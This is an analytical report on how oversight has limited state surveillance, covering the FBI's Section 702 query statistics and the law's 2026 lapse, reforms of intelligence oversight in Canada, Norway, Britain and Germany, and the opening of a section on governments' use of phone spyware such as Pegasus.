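Changes to the FBI's software and approval rules did the most to limit its searches of Americans' messages. The FBI made these changes under pressure from a court, Justice Department lawyers and a Congress that had to keep renewing Section 702, the surveillance power it created in 2008 after President Bush's warrantless wiretapping. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans in one large store of Section 702 messages fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to 7,413 in 2025. Officials count and check these searches and publish the results, so Section 702 offers a rare chance to measure what oversight achieves.

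### How the FBI gets Americans' messages

Suppose the NSA wants the emails of an arms dealer in Dubai who uses an American email service. Under ordinary FISA rules, it would need a judge's approval to target him. Under Section 702, an analyst only has to record why the dealer seems to be a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful intelligence. The email company must then hand over his messages. Once a year, the secret FISA court reviews the kinds of intelligence the government wants and the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching their messages, but it never considers the dealer himself. The government's application for the court's yearly approval is called a certification.

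The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than two years earlier. Analysts must choose each target individually, which makes Section 702 more selective than the old phone-records programme. But if a shipping clerk in Ohio answers the dealer's email, the government gets the clerk's message too. The government calls this "incidental" collection. The law forbids it to target Americans, or to target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages.

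The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025 these were about 3% of all targets, or some 10,500. An agent who becomes interested in the clerk can search these targets' messages for the clerk's name, phone number or email address. This is called a US-person query, and US persons include permanent residents and American companies as well as citizens. No judge has to approve the query, but the agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep it narrow. Critics call these queries "backdoor searches" because the FBI would have needed a court order to tap the clerk's email directly.

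### Protesters, donors and a judge

The Justice Department's National Security Division checks the FBI's searches and must report every violation it finds to the secret court. For several years it found few problems, but from about 2016 it found more and more improper searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an agent could search for a long list of people using a single justification.

In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as agents applied them, violated the law and the Fourth Amendment. The government appealed. According to Lawfare, the appeal court upheld the ruling because the FBI kept inadequate records, and did not decide whether the FBI also had to document its reasons better. The FBI then required agents to give a reason before they could read the results of a US-person query, but let them pick the reason from a menu.

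The improper searches continued. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) lists some that reviewers found in 2020 and 2021. The FBI searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. According to the court's April 2022 opinion, the analyst who searched for the donors said that the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the reviewers thought that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough foreign connection. In an opinion a year later, the court described a search for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief's alleged civil rights violations.

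All of these searches were abuse as defined here, because they broke the legal rules for searching. It is less clear that anyone meant to spy on political opponents. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) attributes the searches on racial justice protesters and January 6 suspects more to "confusion and incompetence than malice". The range of targets supports this, since the two groups had little in common politically. But deliberate misuse would be easy with a tool that agents can use on 19,000 donors by mistake, and the NSA's watch lists of the 1960s also began with a question about foreign influence.

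In September 2021 the court called the violations "substantial and persistent". The FBI had reported that over three months it made no US-person queries solely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity". But the court kept allowing the collection, and the most effective changes came nearly three years after its 2018 ruling.

### Why the number fell

| 12 months to November | FBI US-person queries | Main changes in that period |
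|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Attorney general authorises an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | FBI systems stop searching Section 702 messages by default; lawyers must approve batches of 100 or more; agents must write their own reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director must approve searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated carelessness; lawyers must approve all batches; one of the main search systems loses access to the messages |
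| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires approval and an audit of every US-person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI switches off and rebuilds a filter that ran uncounted searches |

These official figures count unique search terms, so a name that agents searched for 50 times counts once. The often-quoted figure of up to 3.4 million for 2021 comes from an older counting method. If one name in a batch belonged to an American, the FBI counted the whole batch, so the totals include some foreigners. Most of the jump in 2021 came from one investigation into foreign hackers who were attacking American infrastructure. That makes 2020 a fairer starting point, and the number fell by 86% from then to 2022.

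The default setting probably explains most of that drop. Until the summer of 2021, an agent who looked someone up in the FBI's main systems also searched the Section 702 messages unless the agent remembered to exclude them. The FBI had set the systems up this way so that agents wouldn't miss a threat. After the Justice Department's leaders ordered a change, agents had to choose to include the messages. The court compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, found a "precipitous decline", and could see no other explanation.

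Agents had therefore never meant to run many of the searches that disappeared. Ending these searches still improved privacy, because an accidental search can put someone's messages on an agent's screen. But because they were accidental, the drop in searches is weaker evidence that agents became more careful.

The error rate is better evidence of that. Reviewers found that 9.4% of the searches they checked in 2021 failed the legal standard, compared with 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year after April 2024. In that last year, they checked 9,089 US-person queries and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard, 37 of them only because of typing errors and 18 because the agent had too little evidence. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the reviewers' judgements and did not check individual searches itself. ODNI's *Section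 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a similar compliance rate of 98.9%.

The number of searches fell by another 90% between 2023 and 2024. Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act in April 2024, and its supporters promoted it as containing 56 reforms. The law may not explain the drop, but it did add some important limits. It required a lawyer or supervisor to approve every US-person query in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit each of these queries within 180 days. It also barred the FBI from searching solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

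But much of the law put existing FBI rules into statute, and the drop in searches had probably begun before it passed. In September 2023, near the end of that year's count, the FBI disconnected one of its main search systems from the messages and required agents to write down their reasons before searching. It also extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to all batch jobs. Agents ran 153 batch jobs between March and November 2022, but only two between September 2023 and May 2024. Nobody has separated the effect of the law from the effect of these earlier changes.

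Oversight may also have reduced the number of searches by discouraging some agents from running lawful ones. Officials told the inspector general about "audit fatigue" and colleagues who feared "FISA jail", their name for the penalties. Several worried that the FBI could miss a threat. But none of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and neither the FBI nor its reviewers had studied why searches were declining.

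The risk of losing Section 702 probably also led the FBI to limit its searches. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023, and the FBI introduced its penalties that June, after members of Congress had asked what happened to employees who broke the rules. The timing fits this explanation, although the court had also been pressing the FBI for years.

The FBI's 2025 total was 34% higher than the year before, though ODNI describes it as "slightly increased". Up to half of the rise may come from searches for evidence that prosecutors had to preserve or share with defendants, which grew from 113 to 1,081, though that count includes repeats. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 search terms for Americans in 2025, up from 3,755 in 2023 and more than the FBI's total. The 2024 law's main limits on searching apply only to the FBI.

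Some of the FBI's internal checks have also weakened. Its audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, its head left in April 2025, and the law's requirement to audit every search was due to end a year later. The law also bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI classed his appointment as a career one, so the ban did not apply to him. The inspector general found no violation, but the ban is a weak protection if a president can put an outsider in a job the FBI calls non-political.

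### The searches nobody counted

The official totals of US-person queries for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. The National Security Division's lawyers can't use the FBI's main database, so they learn about it partly by watching agents work. In August 2024 they learned of a filter that let an agent open a foreign target's messages, choose a person from the list of people the target had been in touch with, and see only that person's messages. If the person was American, this amounted to a US-person query, but the software did not record it as one, and the agent did not have to write a reason or get a lawyer's approval.

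The lawyers told the court promptly but took months to decide that searches made with the filter counted as queries. The FBI did not switch off the filter until early 2025, and it later restored a version that records each search. The public learned of the problem in September 2025, when the government released the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

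Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true totals are therefore unknown and that the 2024 law's apparent success is "anything but". The government's lawyers replied, in effect, that most of the filtered searches were probably lawful, because the filter could only narrow the results of an earlier search, and if that search was justified, the narrower one usually was too. This is reasonable up to a point, but the reason for reading a foreign target's messages may not justify singling out one American among his contacts, and without records nobody can check whether it did.

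The missing searches cast little doubt on the large drop in 2021 and 2022, which followed a change to the default setting and was examined by the court at the time. They matter more for the later figures, which even a few thousand extra searches would change greatly. They also weaken the claim of near-perfect compliance, because it covers only searches that the software recorded and labelled correctly.

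The problem may persist. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that on March 17, 2026 the court approved another year of collection but objected to tools agencies had built to process the messages. The ruling was still secret when Section 702 lapsed in June.

### Should the FBI need a warrant?

In 2024 the House came within one vote of requiring a warrant, or a similar court order, for US-person queries. The main argument for a warrant is that the government should not be able to get around the Fourth Amendment by collecting an American's messages while targeting a foreigner. The FBI's lawyers can reduce mistakes, but they work for the agency that wants the information. Just Security also says that fewer searches make a warrant requirement more practical. Most proposals would let the FBI check whether an American had been in contact with a target, and require a warrant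 only to read the messages. Just Security calculates from official figures that this would remove 62% to 98% of the warrant applications.

Applied to the 2025 total, that range would leave between 150 and 2,800 applications a year. By ODNI's count, the secret court issued 278 individual surveillance and search orders in 2025, so it could probably handle 150 applications, but 2,800 would be about ten times its present load.

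The government mainly replies that a query collects nothing new, because the agencies already hold the messages lawfully. Officials also say that agents often need to search before they have enough evidence for a warrant. If the FBI finds an American engineer's address on a foreign hacker's list, for example, it may not know whether she is an accomplice or a victim. ODNI reports that at least 786 of the 2025 searches were mainly meant to protect the person concerned. The proposal that failed in 2024 had exceptions for emergencies, consent and known cyber threats, which would cover some but not all of these cases.

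The courts disagree about whether searching lawfully collected messages is a new intrusion. *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) examines the main case, in which a Brooklyn man pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that the government could collect Americans' messages incidentally, but held that searching them later was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled in December 2024 that the FBI's warrantless searches had been unconstitutional. The secret court, however, has rejected the idea that searches for Americans' messages generally need a warrant. Because it approves the FBI's procedures, its view governs what agents do unless Congress or the Supreme Court decides otherwise.

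A warrant would be a stronger check than approval by an FBI lawyer, and the record of misuse is a good reason to want one. But a warrant rule would have had the same gap as the 2024 law, because no one would apply for a warrant if the software didn't classify using a filter as a search.

### How the law lapsed but the collection continued

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. In spring 2026, Congress passed two short extensions that moved the deadline to June 12. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had accused several of the president's prominent critics of mortgage fraud. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Democrats opposed an extension after the choice became public, and the law lapsed.

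Collection continued after the law lapsed. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the 2008 act lets existing orders run until they expire. The secret court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, which would last until March 17, 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. Companies must still hand over messages, and the court can punish those that refuse. The court also keeps its oversight powers, so the FBI must still follow the search rules.

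Once the orders expire, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target whose messages it wants to collect inside the United States. It could not get orders for anywhere near 350,000 people. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify what intelligence it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Like Bush's secret programme, such an order would raise the question of whether a president can authorise surveillance that Congress has not.

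In November the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore Section 702. The government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Supporters hoped to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, criticised the plan because a new Democratic majority would probably demand reforms. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported that advocacy groups also wanted to keep Section 702 out of the bill. The two chambers' negotiators had not settled the question by November 18, the date of the latest information in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which was published on December 4.

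Section 702 has a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless Congress renews it. At the earlier renewals, this deadline forced Congress to return to the subject, but members demanded limits only once they knew about the abuse. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 with no substantive change. In 2018, after Snowden's leaks, it required court-approved search rules and a record of every US-person query. In 2024, after the court's opinions about protesters and donors had become public, it required approvals and audits.

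A deadline also gives the agencies a chance to ask for broader powers. The 2024 law widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help with surveillance, and Congress later dropped an attempt to narrow that range. The Brennan Center argues that the law did more to expand surveillance than to restrain it.

In 2026 the sunset clause let opponents block a renewal under leaders they did not trust, but the surveillance continued under existing orders. Opponents could therefore let the law lapse with little immediate risk to intelligence, but the administration also had less reason to offer them concessions. Congress could make a future deadline more powerful by ending existing orders on the same day as the law, but it would then have to accept a sudden loss of intelligence if the two sides failed to agree.

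## How did oversight fare in Britain, Germany, Canada and Norway?

Inquiries in Canada and Norway curbed police spying on parties and activists, and the change has largely lasted. Britain and Germany, much like the United States, kept most of the bulk collection programmes that became public after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, but put them under detailed laws and had judges approve them in advance. In all four countries, the agencies' existing supervisors missed or tolerated serious abuses, which mostly came to light through former officers, journalists and campaigners.

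### Canada takes intelligence away from the police

In October 1970 the Front de libération du Québec (FLQ), a violent separatist group, kidnapped a British diplomat and murdered a Quebec minister. At the time, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) handled domestic intelligence as well as policing, and its officers began breaking the law to prevent more attacks. In 1972 they burned down a barn to stop FLQ sympathisers and American Black Panthers from meeting there, and they broke into a left-wing news agency in Montreal to steal its files. In 1973 they secretly copied computer tapes listing the members of the Parti Québécois, a legal party that sought independence through elections.

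No oversight body discovered any of this. In 1976 a former RCMP officer, on trial over a bombing, testified about the break-in at the news agency. The Parti Québécois won Quebec's election that November and set up an inquiry into the RCMP the following June. The federal government had resisted a full inquiry, but within weeks it appointed its own, led by the judge David McDonald. Competition between parties helped, as theories of democratic restraint predict, because a party the police had spied on won office and could investigate them. But the Parti Québécois governed only a province, and the Supreme Court soon limited its inquiry's power to investigate a federal police force.

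The McDonald Commission recommended in 1981 that a civilian agency with no power of arrest take over domestic intelligence. Parliament created such an agency, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), in 1984. The law barred CSIS from investigating lawful protest and dissent unless they were linked to a listed threat, such as espionage or political violence. It also required CSIS to get a warrant from a Federal Court judge before using intrusive methods. A new review committee could read nearly all of CSIS's files but could only make recommendations.

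CSIS inherited many of the RCMP's officers and habits. In 1987 the review committee reported that the "counter-subversion" branch had files on about 30,000 people and recommended abolishing the branch. The government closed it that year. The Cold War had not yet ended, so the closure is fairly good evidence that outside review reduced political surveillance. The director of CSIS had also just resigned over false information in a warrant application, which probably contributed to the closure.

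Later cases show that reviewers and courts could achieve more together than alone. Reviewers could see the files but had no power to give orders, and the judges who had that power otherwise knew only what CSIS told them. In 2013 the judge Richard Mosley read a public report by the commissioner who reviewed Canada's electronic eavesdropping agency. It led him to discover that CSIS had obtained warrants to intercept Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask foreign allies to help. In 2016 another judge, Simon Noël, ruled that CSIS had for ten years illegally kept metadata unrelated to any threat. He had learned of the practice from the review committee's annual report.

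Parliament responded to Noël's ruling in 2019 with a law that replaced the separate watchdogs with the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can follow a case from one federal agency to another. The law also created an Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve some surveillance authorisations before they take effect and has refused parts of several. But it gave CSIS a legal way to keep datasets about Canadians with a court's approval.

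Canada has also weakened the separation between gathering intelligence and acting on it. A 2015 law let CSIS disrupt threats as well as investigate them, with a judge's warrant if the disruption would otherwise be illegal. Parliament tightened the limits on this power in 2019, but in 2024 made it easier for CSIS to obtain and keep information. In June 2025 the government introduced a bill that would let police and CSIS demand some basic facts about a company's customers without a warrant.

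### Norway opens its files

Norway's Labour Party governed almost continuously for twenty years after the Second World War. The Communists, and later a small socialist party that opposed NATO, were to its left. The security police kept files on people in both parties, and in the Maoist movement of the 1970s, for legal political activity.

In 1994, after journalists and former insiders had described some of this, the Norwegian parliament appointed a commission led by a Supreme Court judge, Ketil Lund. The commission examined the security police's archives and reported in 1996 that the police had tapped phones for years on thin evidence, hidden microphones without any legal basis and kept records on some children. It also found that people in the Labour Party and trade unions had worked closely with the security police and passed on information about communists.

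The police needed a court order to tap a phone, but judges approved nearly every request. A control committee appointed by the government had supervised the service since 1972 but did not stop the abuse. Elections also did little to stop it, because the targets' parties were too small to win power and most voters distrusted them.

Later in 1996 it emerged that the security police had looked in the archives of the former East German secret police for information about Berge Furre, a member of Lund's commission, while he was investigating the Norwegian service. The head of the service and the minister who had been responsible for it resigned. In 1999 parliament passed a temporary law that let people ask to see their files and gave some of them compensation. Few of the American targets described earlier got anything comparable without suing.

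Parliament had already created a permanent replacement for the control committee in 1995, the EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian initials for intelligence, surveillance and security. Its seven members cannot be sitting members of parliament. They inspect the services' offices and search their computer systems. They cannot order a service to stop, but they report to parliament, and the services usually comply. In 2019 the committee reported that the security police had unlawfully collected large amounts of information about Norwegians' air travel. This was less serious than bugging a political party, and the committee discovered it without a leak.

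The EOS Committee's work has also led to wider powers. In 2016 it told parliament that the law on foreign intelligence was unclear about metadata concerning people in Norway. Parliament responded with a 2020 law that lets the foreign intelligence service store metadata in bulk from cross-border communications for up to 18 months. A court must approve searches of the data, and the committee can ask the court to stop unlawful collection and order deletion. Norwegians argued about this system for years before it began, whereas the British learned about much of theirs after it had run for over a decade.

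### Britain's secret powers

For most of the twentieth century, Britain tapped phones and ran MI5, its domestic intelligence service, without a statute governing either. In 1985 Cathy Massiter, a former MI5 officer, revealed on television that MI5 had kept files on leaders of the National Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group now called Liberty. Two of them, Patricia Hewitt and Harriet Harman, later became cabinet ministers. Parliament passed a law on phone tapping in 1985 and one on MI5 in 1989.

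These laws left out some very large programmes. A 1984 telecommunications act let ministers give phone companies secret directions in the interests of national security, and the agencies used it to collect communications metadata in bulk. The agencies also held "bulk personal datasets", which are files on large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to them. In October 2016, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, quoted an official description of these datasets, which included telephone directories and financial records. The description acknowledged that each dataset could be innocuous alone, but that combining them could increase the intrusion into people's privacy. The tribunal also quoted a March 2015 report by Parliament's intelligence committee, which said that no legislation set out rules for using the datasets.

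According to Privacy International, the campaign group that brought the case, the tribunal found the metadata collection unlawful from March 1998 until November 2015, and the datasets unlawful from about 2006 until March 2015. Both periods ended when the government publicly admitted what it was doing. The tribunal relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to interfere with privacy only under rules that people can know about. Once the government had published its rules and improved supervision, the tribunal accepted them. Privacy International argued that the powers were still unlawful after 2015 and that the oversight remained "deeply inadequate".

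Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 put the rules on interception, hacking and bulk datasets into a single statute. It introduced a "double lock", under which a minister signs a warrant and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect, except in emergencies. Inspectors from the commissioner's office later check how the agencies used the warrants. Critics called the act the "snooper's charter" because it kept almost all the bulk powers that Snowden's leaks and the court cases had exposed.

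The double lock soon failed. In 2019 MI5 told the commissioner's office that it had been storing intercepted material in computer systems where it could not ensure that staff deleted the material on time or limited access to it. Some people in MI5 had known about the problem for years, while its warrant applications assured ministers and judges that proper safeguards were in place. The commissioner called the handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". Liberty's lawsuit made the problem public. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law between 2014 and 2019, but it did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

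Police surveillance of political groups continued long after the MI5 scandal of 1985. Between 1968 and 2008, a secret unit of London's police sent officers to live under false names among mostly left-wing activists, and some officers deceived women into long relationships. Activists exposed an officer from a similar unit in 2010, and the government set up a public inquiry in 2015. The inquiry's first interim report, in 2023, concluded that the London unit's results had not justified its methods, and that the unit would soon have had to close if the public had known about those methods.

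Abuse has continued on a smaller scale, but the tribunal has become more willing to act. In December 2024 it ruled that police in Northern Ireland had unlawfully spied on two journalists to find a source. It cancelled the authorisation and awarded each journalist £4,000. The tribunal still relies on the agencies to tell the truth. In 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had given false evidence to three courts in a case about an informant.

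Parliament widened the powers again in 2024. The agencies can use a simpler procedure for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as public records. Once a judicial commissioner approves a category, an agency can add datasets to it without separate approval. The 2024 law also expanded searches of internet connection records, which show the services a device has contacted, and gave the government more power over technology companies. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in 2025 after the government reportedly ordered it, under the 2016 act, to provide access. The government tried to keep the existence of the legal case secret, but the tribunal refused.

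### A court the government does not control

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 states of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Germany and Norway. Canada has no equivalent court above its own. Britain passed its laws of 1985 and 1989 after complaints to the court. In the first case, James Malone, an antiques dealer, won a ruling that British law on phone tapping was too obscure to protect anyone. Hewitt and Harman brought the second case.

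The European Court of Human Rights gave the main ruling on bulk interception in May 2021, in *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards" that become more important as analysts move from storing messages to reading them. It found three fundamental faults in the British system. Nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for search terms linked to a particular person. Voorhoof (2021) notes that the court also found a violation of journalists' right to protect their sources, and that the 2016 act had already replaced the law the court examined.

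The ruling came nearly eight years after the first complaint, but it led Britain to require independent approval before analysts search bulk interceptions for journalists' sources. The court also gave governments a good deal of freedom. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), a critical commentary, points out that the court stopped treating access to stored data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. The New York appeals court that considered the FBI's searches had moved toward treating such access as a separate intrusion.

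The European Court of Human Rights cannot strike down a national law and relies on governments to carry out its rulings. In 2015 it found that Russia's interception system violated the convention, but within weeks Russia passed a law allowing its own Constitutional Court to reject such rulings. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022. In 2016 the Strasbourg court faulted Hungary for letting a minister authorise surveillance without adequate independent supervision. Britain introduced judicial approval that year, but Hungary had still not fixed its law almost a decade later. An international court therefore seems to help most in countries where governments already respect judges, and those countries have less abuse to correct.

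### Germany's cycle of rulings and new powers

In October 2013, after reports that the NSA had targeted her phone, Angela Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable. A parliamentary inquiry set up the next year found that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had also spied on allies. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the BND searched satellite traffic for phone numbers and email addresses that the NSA supplied. Tens of thousands of these concerned European governments, companies or other targets that the BND should have rejected. The BND's own search terms also covered allied governments.

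The government refused to show the inquiry's members the NSA's list of search terms and let a special investigator see it instead. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal, partly to protect cooperation with the United States. In a report leaked that year, the federal data protection commissioner listed 18 serious legal violations at Bad Aibling and complained that the BND had restricted her inspection. She could lodge formal complaints but could not make the BND stop the violations.

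Parliament responded with a new BND law in October 2016. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, published a statement that the law had legalised existing practices exposed by Snowden. Foreign journalists and press-freedom groups challenged the law, and in May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional. The court held that Germany's constitution protects the communications of foreigners abroad from the German state, but it did not ban bulk surveillance. American courts have generally not interpreted their own constitution as protecting foreigners abroad in this way. erdgeist (2020), writing for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the old law "grossly unconstitutional" and observed that mass surveillance could continue with more oversight.

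In Germany, a revised law created the Independent Control Council in 2022. Six former federal judges decide whether many of the BND's surveillance orders are lawful before they take effect, and a separate staff inspects the agency's work. This oversight is much stronger than what existed in 2013, but Kelber, a former data protection commissioner, recalls that members left the council in 2024 during a dispute about unclear roles and the president's powers.

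In 2024 the Constitutional Court also found fault with the BND's surveillance of communications between Germany and other countries, and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to correct the law. The government responded with a broader bill that rewrote the rules for both the BND and the BfV, the domestic intelligence service. The Bundestag passed the bill on November 13, 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). Parliament has therefore already approved the "current proposals" to widen German surveillance.

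*German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* (Martin, 2026) calls the law the biggest overhaul of Germany's spy laws since the war. The agencies may attack hostile hackers' servers and sabotage adversaries' supply chains. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the BfV, the domestic intelligence agency, may hack devices, analyse data with AI and match faces against images on the internet. It may also secretly enter homes, but only under strict conditions and with prior approval. The government has serious reasons for the law, including Russian sabotage, plans to attack German arms executives and past terrorist plots that Germany stopped only because of foreign tips.

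Supporters and critics disagree about whether the reform strengthens or weakens oversight. *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (Rath, 2026) reports that the government's plan brought both agencies under the control council, which would supervise them in a "court-like" way. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told the Bundestag that this strengthened supervision (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). The council's president, Josef Hoch, also rejected claims that the government was weakening oversight in an interview with Rath (2026, *Geheimdienstreform*).

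Kelber (2026), in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*, made the most detailed case against the July draft. He argued that moving inspections away from the data protection commissioner would waste decades of experience. The council would be unable to compel an agency to show it a file. It would have to tell the agencies two years ahead what it planned to inspect, and ministries could block its reports, even those to parliament's oversight panel. Its first public report on its new work would appear in 2031 at the earliest. Under such rules, the council's judges may have real power over the requests they see but very little over anything else.

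The governing parties amended the bill days before the vote. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, report that the changes slightly increased oversight and better protected people with a professional duty of secrecy, such as lawyers. The amendments also removed the BfV's proposed right to tap into all of the federal police's cameras at once. But Leisegang and Biselli expect the new check before the BND enters a home to be largely ineffective. Expert witnesses had called the draft unconstitutional.

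Part of the dispute was about who might control these systems next. Germany's state and federal domestic intelligence services share a database, and the far-right AfD might soon enter government in Saxony-Anhalt, which would give it access. The new law allows restrictions on cooperation with a state's service. The AfD's Christian Wirth called this a "Lex AfD", a law aimed at his party. Lawmakers were therefore widening surveillance powers while trying to keep some of the resulting data from politicians they expected to misuse it.

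Germany also has an unusual tradition of watching parties that it considers hostile to the constitution. The BfV kept files on many of the Left Party's members of parliament until the Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that its long observation of one, Bodo Ramelow, was unconstitutional. The BfV has treated the AfD as a suspected extremist organisation since 2021, and an appeals court upheld that classification in 2024. Although surveillance that targets people for their politics is abuse by the definition used here, many Germans would argue that a democracy may watch a party that wants to abolish it. Their argument is stronger where the party can see the evidence in court and sometimes win, but the Left Party's case shows that the agency can misjudge who is a threat.

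### Approval, access and the power to stop

| Country | Approval in advance | Review afterwards | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A minister and then a judicial commissioner | Inspectors, and a tribunal that can cancel warrants and order deletion | Judges depend on what agencies tell them |
| Canada | A Federal Court judge, or the Intelligence Commissioner for some ministerial authorisations | A review agency that can only recommend | Reviewers cannot see cabinet secrets |
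| Germany | Mainly the control council | The council's own inspectors and a parliamentary panel | Critics say the council cannot force an agency to show files |
| Norway | A court, for phone taps and searches of stored bulk data | The EOS Committee, which criticises and can ask a court to stop bulk collection | The committee has limited access to some foreign-intelligence secrets |

Unlike a later report, advance approval can prevent harm, but its record in these countries is uneven. Norwegian judges approved phone taps for decades, and British commissioners approved MI5 warrants based on false assurances. Canadian judges did not know how CSIS was carrying out their warrants. Judges usually hear only from the agency requesting surveillance and rarely learn what happens after they approve it.

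Reviewers with access to files found some of what the judges had missed, including metadata that CSIS held unlawfully and the Norwegian police's records of air travel. None of these reviewers could order the agencies to stop, so the outcome depended on how courts, agencies and parliaments responded. Canadian judges enforced the law after reading the review committee's findings, and Norwegian services generally accept the EOS Committee's criticism. The German data protection commissioner's complaints achieved less, because parliament was already legalising much of what she had criticised.

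Full access also matters more than a reviewer's formal title. A court-like council that cannot inspect an agency's files may discover less than a committee that can search the agency's computers itself, even if the committee can only write reports. Norway's EOS Committee is probably the best of these models for finding routine violations, but it oversees small services in a small country and would need many more staff to supervise agencies as large as Britain's.

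### Less surveillance or more law?

Outside review only partly explains why political surveillance fell in Canada and Norway. Canada closed its counter-subversion branch on a reviewer's recommendation. But in Norway, the Cold War had ended and the communist movement had almost disappeared by the time Lund reported, so the police would probably have closed many files anyway. The EOS Committee's later reports are better evidence that the reforms lasted, because its inspectors have looked for similar abuse and found mostly smaller violations.

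There is little sign that bulk surveillance fell in Britain or Germany. No reliable count exists for the years when the programmes were secret, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. But the British act retained the main bulk powers and the 2024 amendments expanded them. German legislators twice responded to exposure or a court ruling by giving the BND clearer authority to continue, and in 2026 they added powers that the court had not asked for. Norway went from little legal authority for bulk collection to a detailed system for it.

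Putting surveillance powers into a statute still forces officials to defend them in public and lets courts compare what an agency does with what the law allows. The tribunal could rule against MI5 in 2023 partly because the rules on deleting data were in an act of Parliament. But a statute also protects the state from challenges based on secrecy. Before 2015 Privacy International could win by showing that the public did not know the rules, whereas a later challenger must persuade a court that published rules, approved by elected legislators, go too far.

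Courts also take much longer to review new powers than legislatures take to pass them. Germany's 2016 law had been in force for more than three years before the Constitutional Court ruled on it, and parliament then had until the end of 2021 to replace it. Opponents of the 2026 law expect to challenge it in the same court. If that case takes as long, the agencies could use the new powers unchanged until about 2031.

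## What did elected governments do with phone spyware?

Several elected governments used phone spyware on opposition politicians, journalists, lawyers and activists, and few officials have been punished for it. Poland has gone furthest in pursuing its own officials, but only after the party that bought the spyware lost an election. A Greek court has convicted four businesspeople but no official. In the seven countries covered here, no minister or intelligence chief is known to have gone to prison for such spying.

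Commercial spyware is a good test of restraint because governments of every type bought much the same product within about a decade. American, British and German agencies built their own bulk collection systems under their own laws, which makes those systems hard to compare. The spyware Pegasus worked the same way in Poland as in Saudi Arabia, so differences in its use probably come from the governments rather than the tool.

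### How investigators find spyware and trace its user

Some versions of Pegasus could take over a phone through a flaw in an app such as iMessage, even if the phone's owner made no mistake. Predator, sold by a group of companies called Intellexa, has similar powers but usually required the target to tap a link. Encrypted messaging doesn't protect against either, because both read messages on the phone itself.

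Most of the forensic evidence comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab. Their technicians search a phone's logs for the names of spyware processes and for connections to servers they have already linked to a spyware seller. Apple and WhatsApp also warn users they believe have been attacked. A clean result is weak evidence that the phone wasn't infected, because spyware can delete its traces and phones don't keep all their logs.

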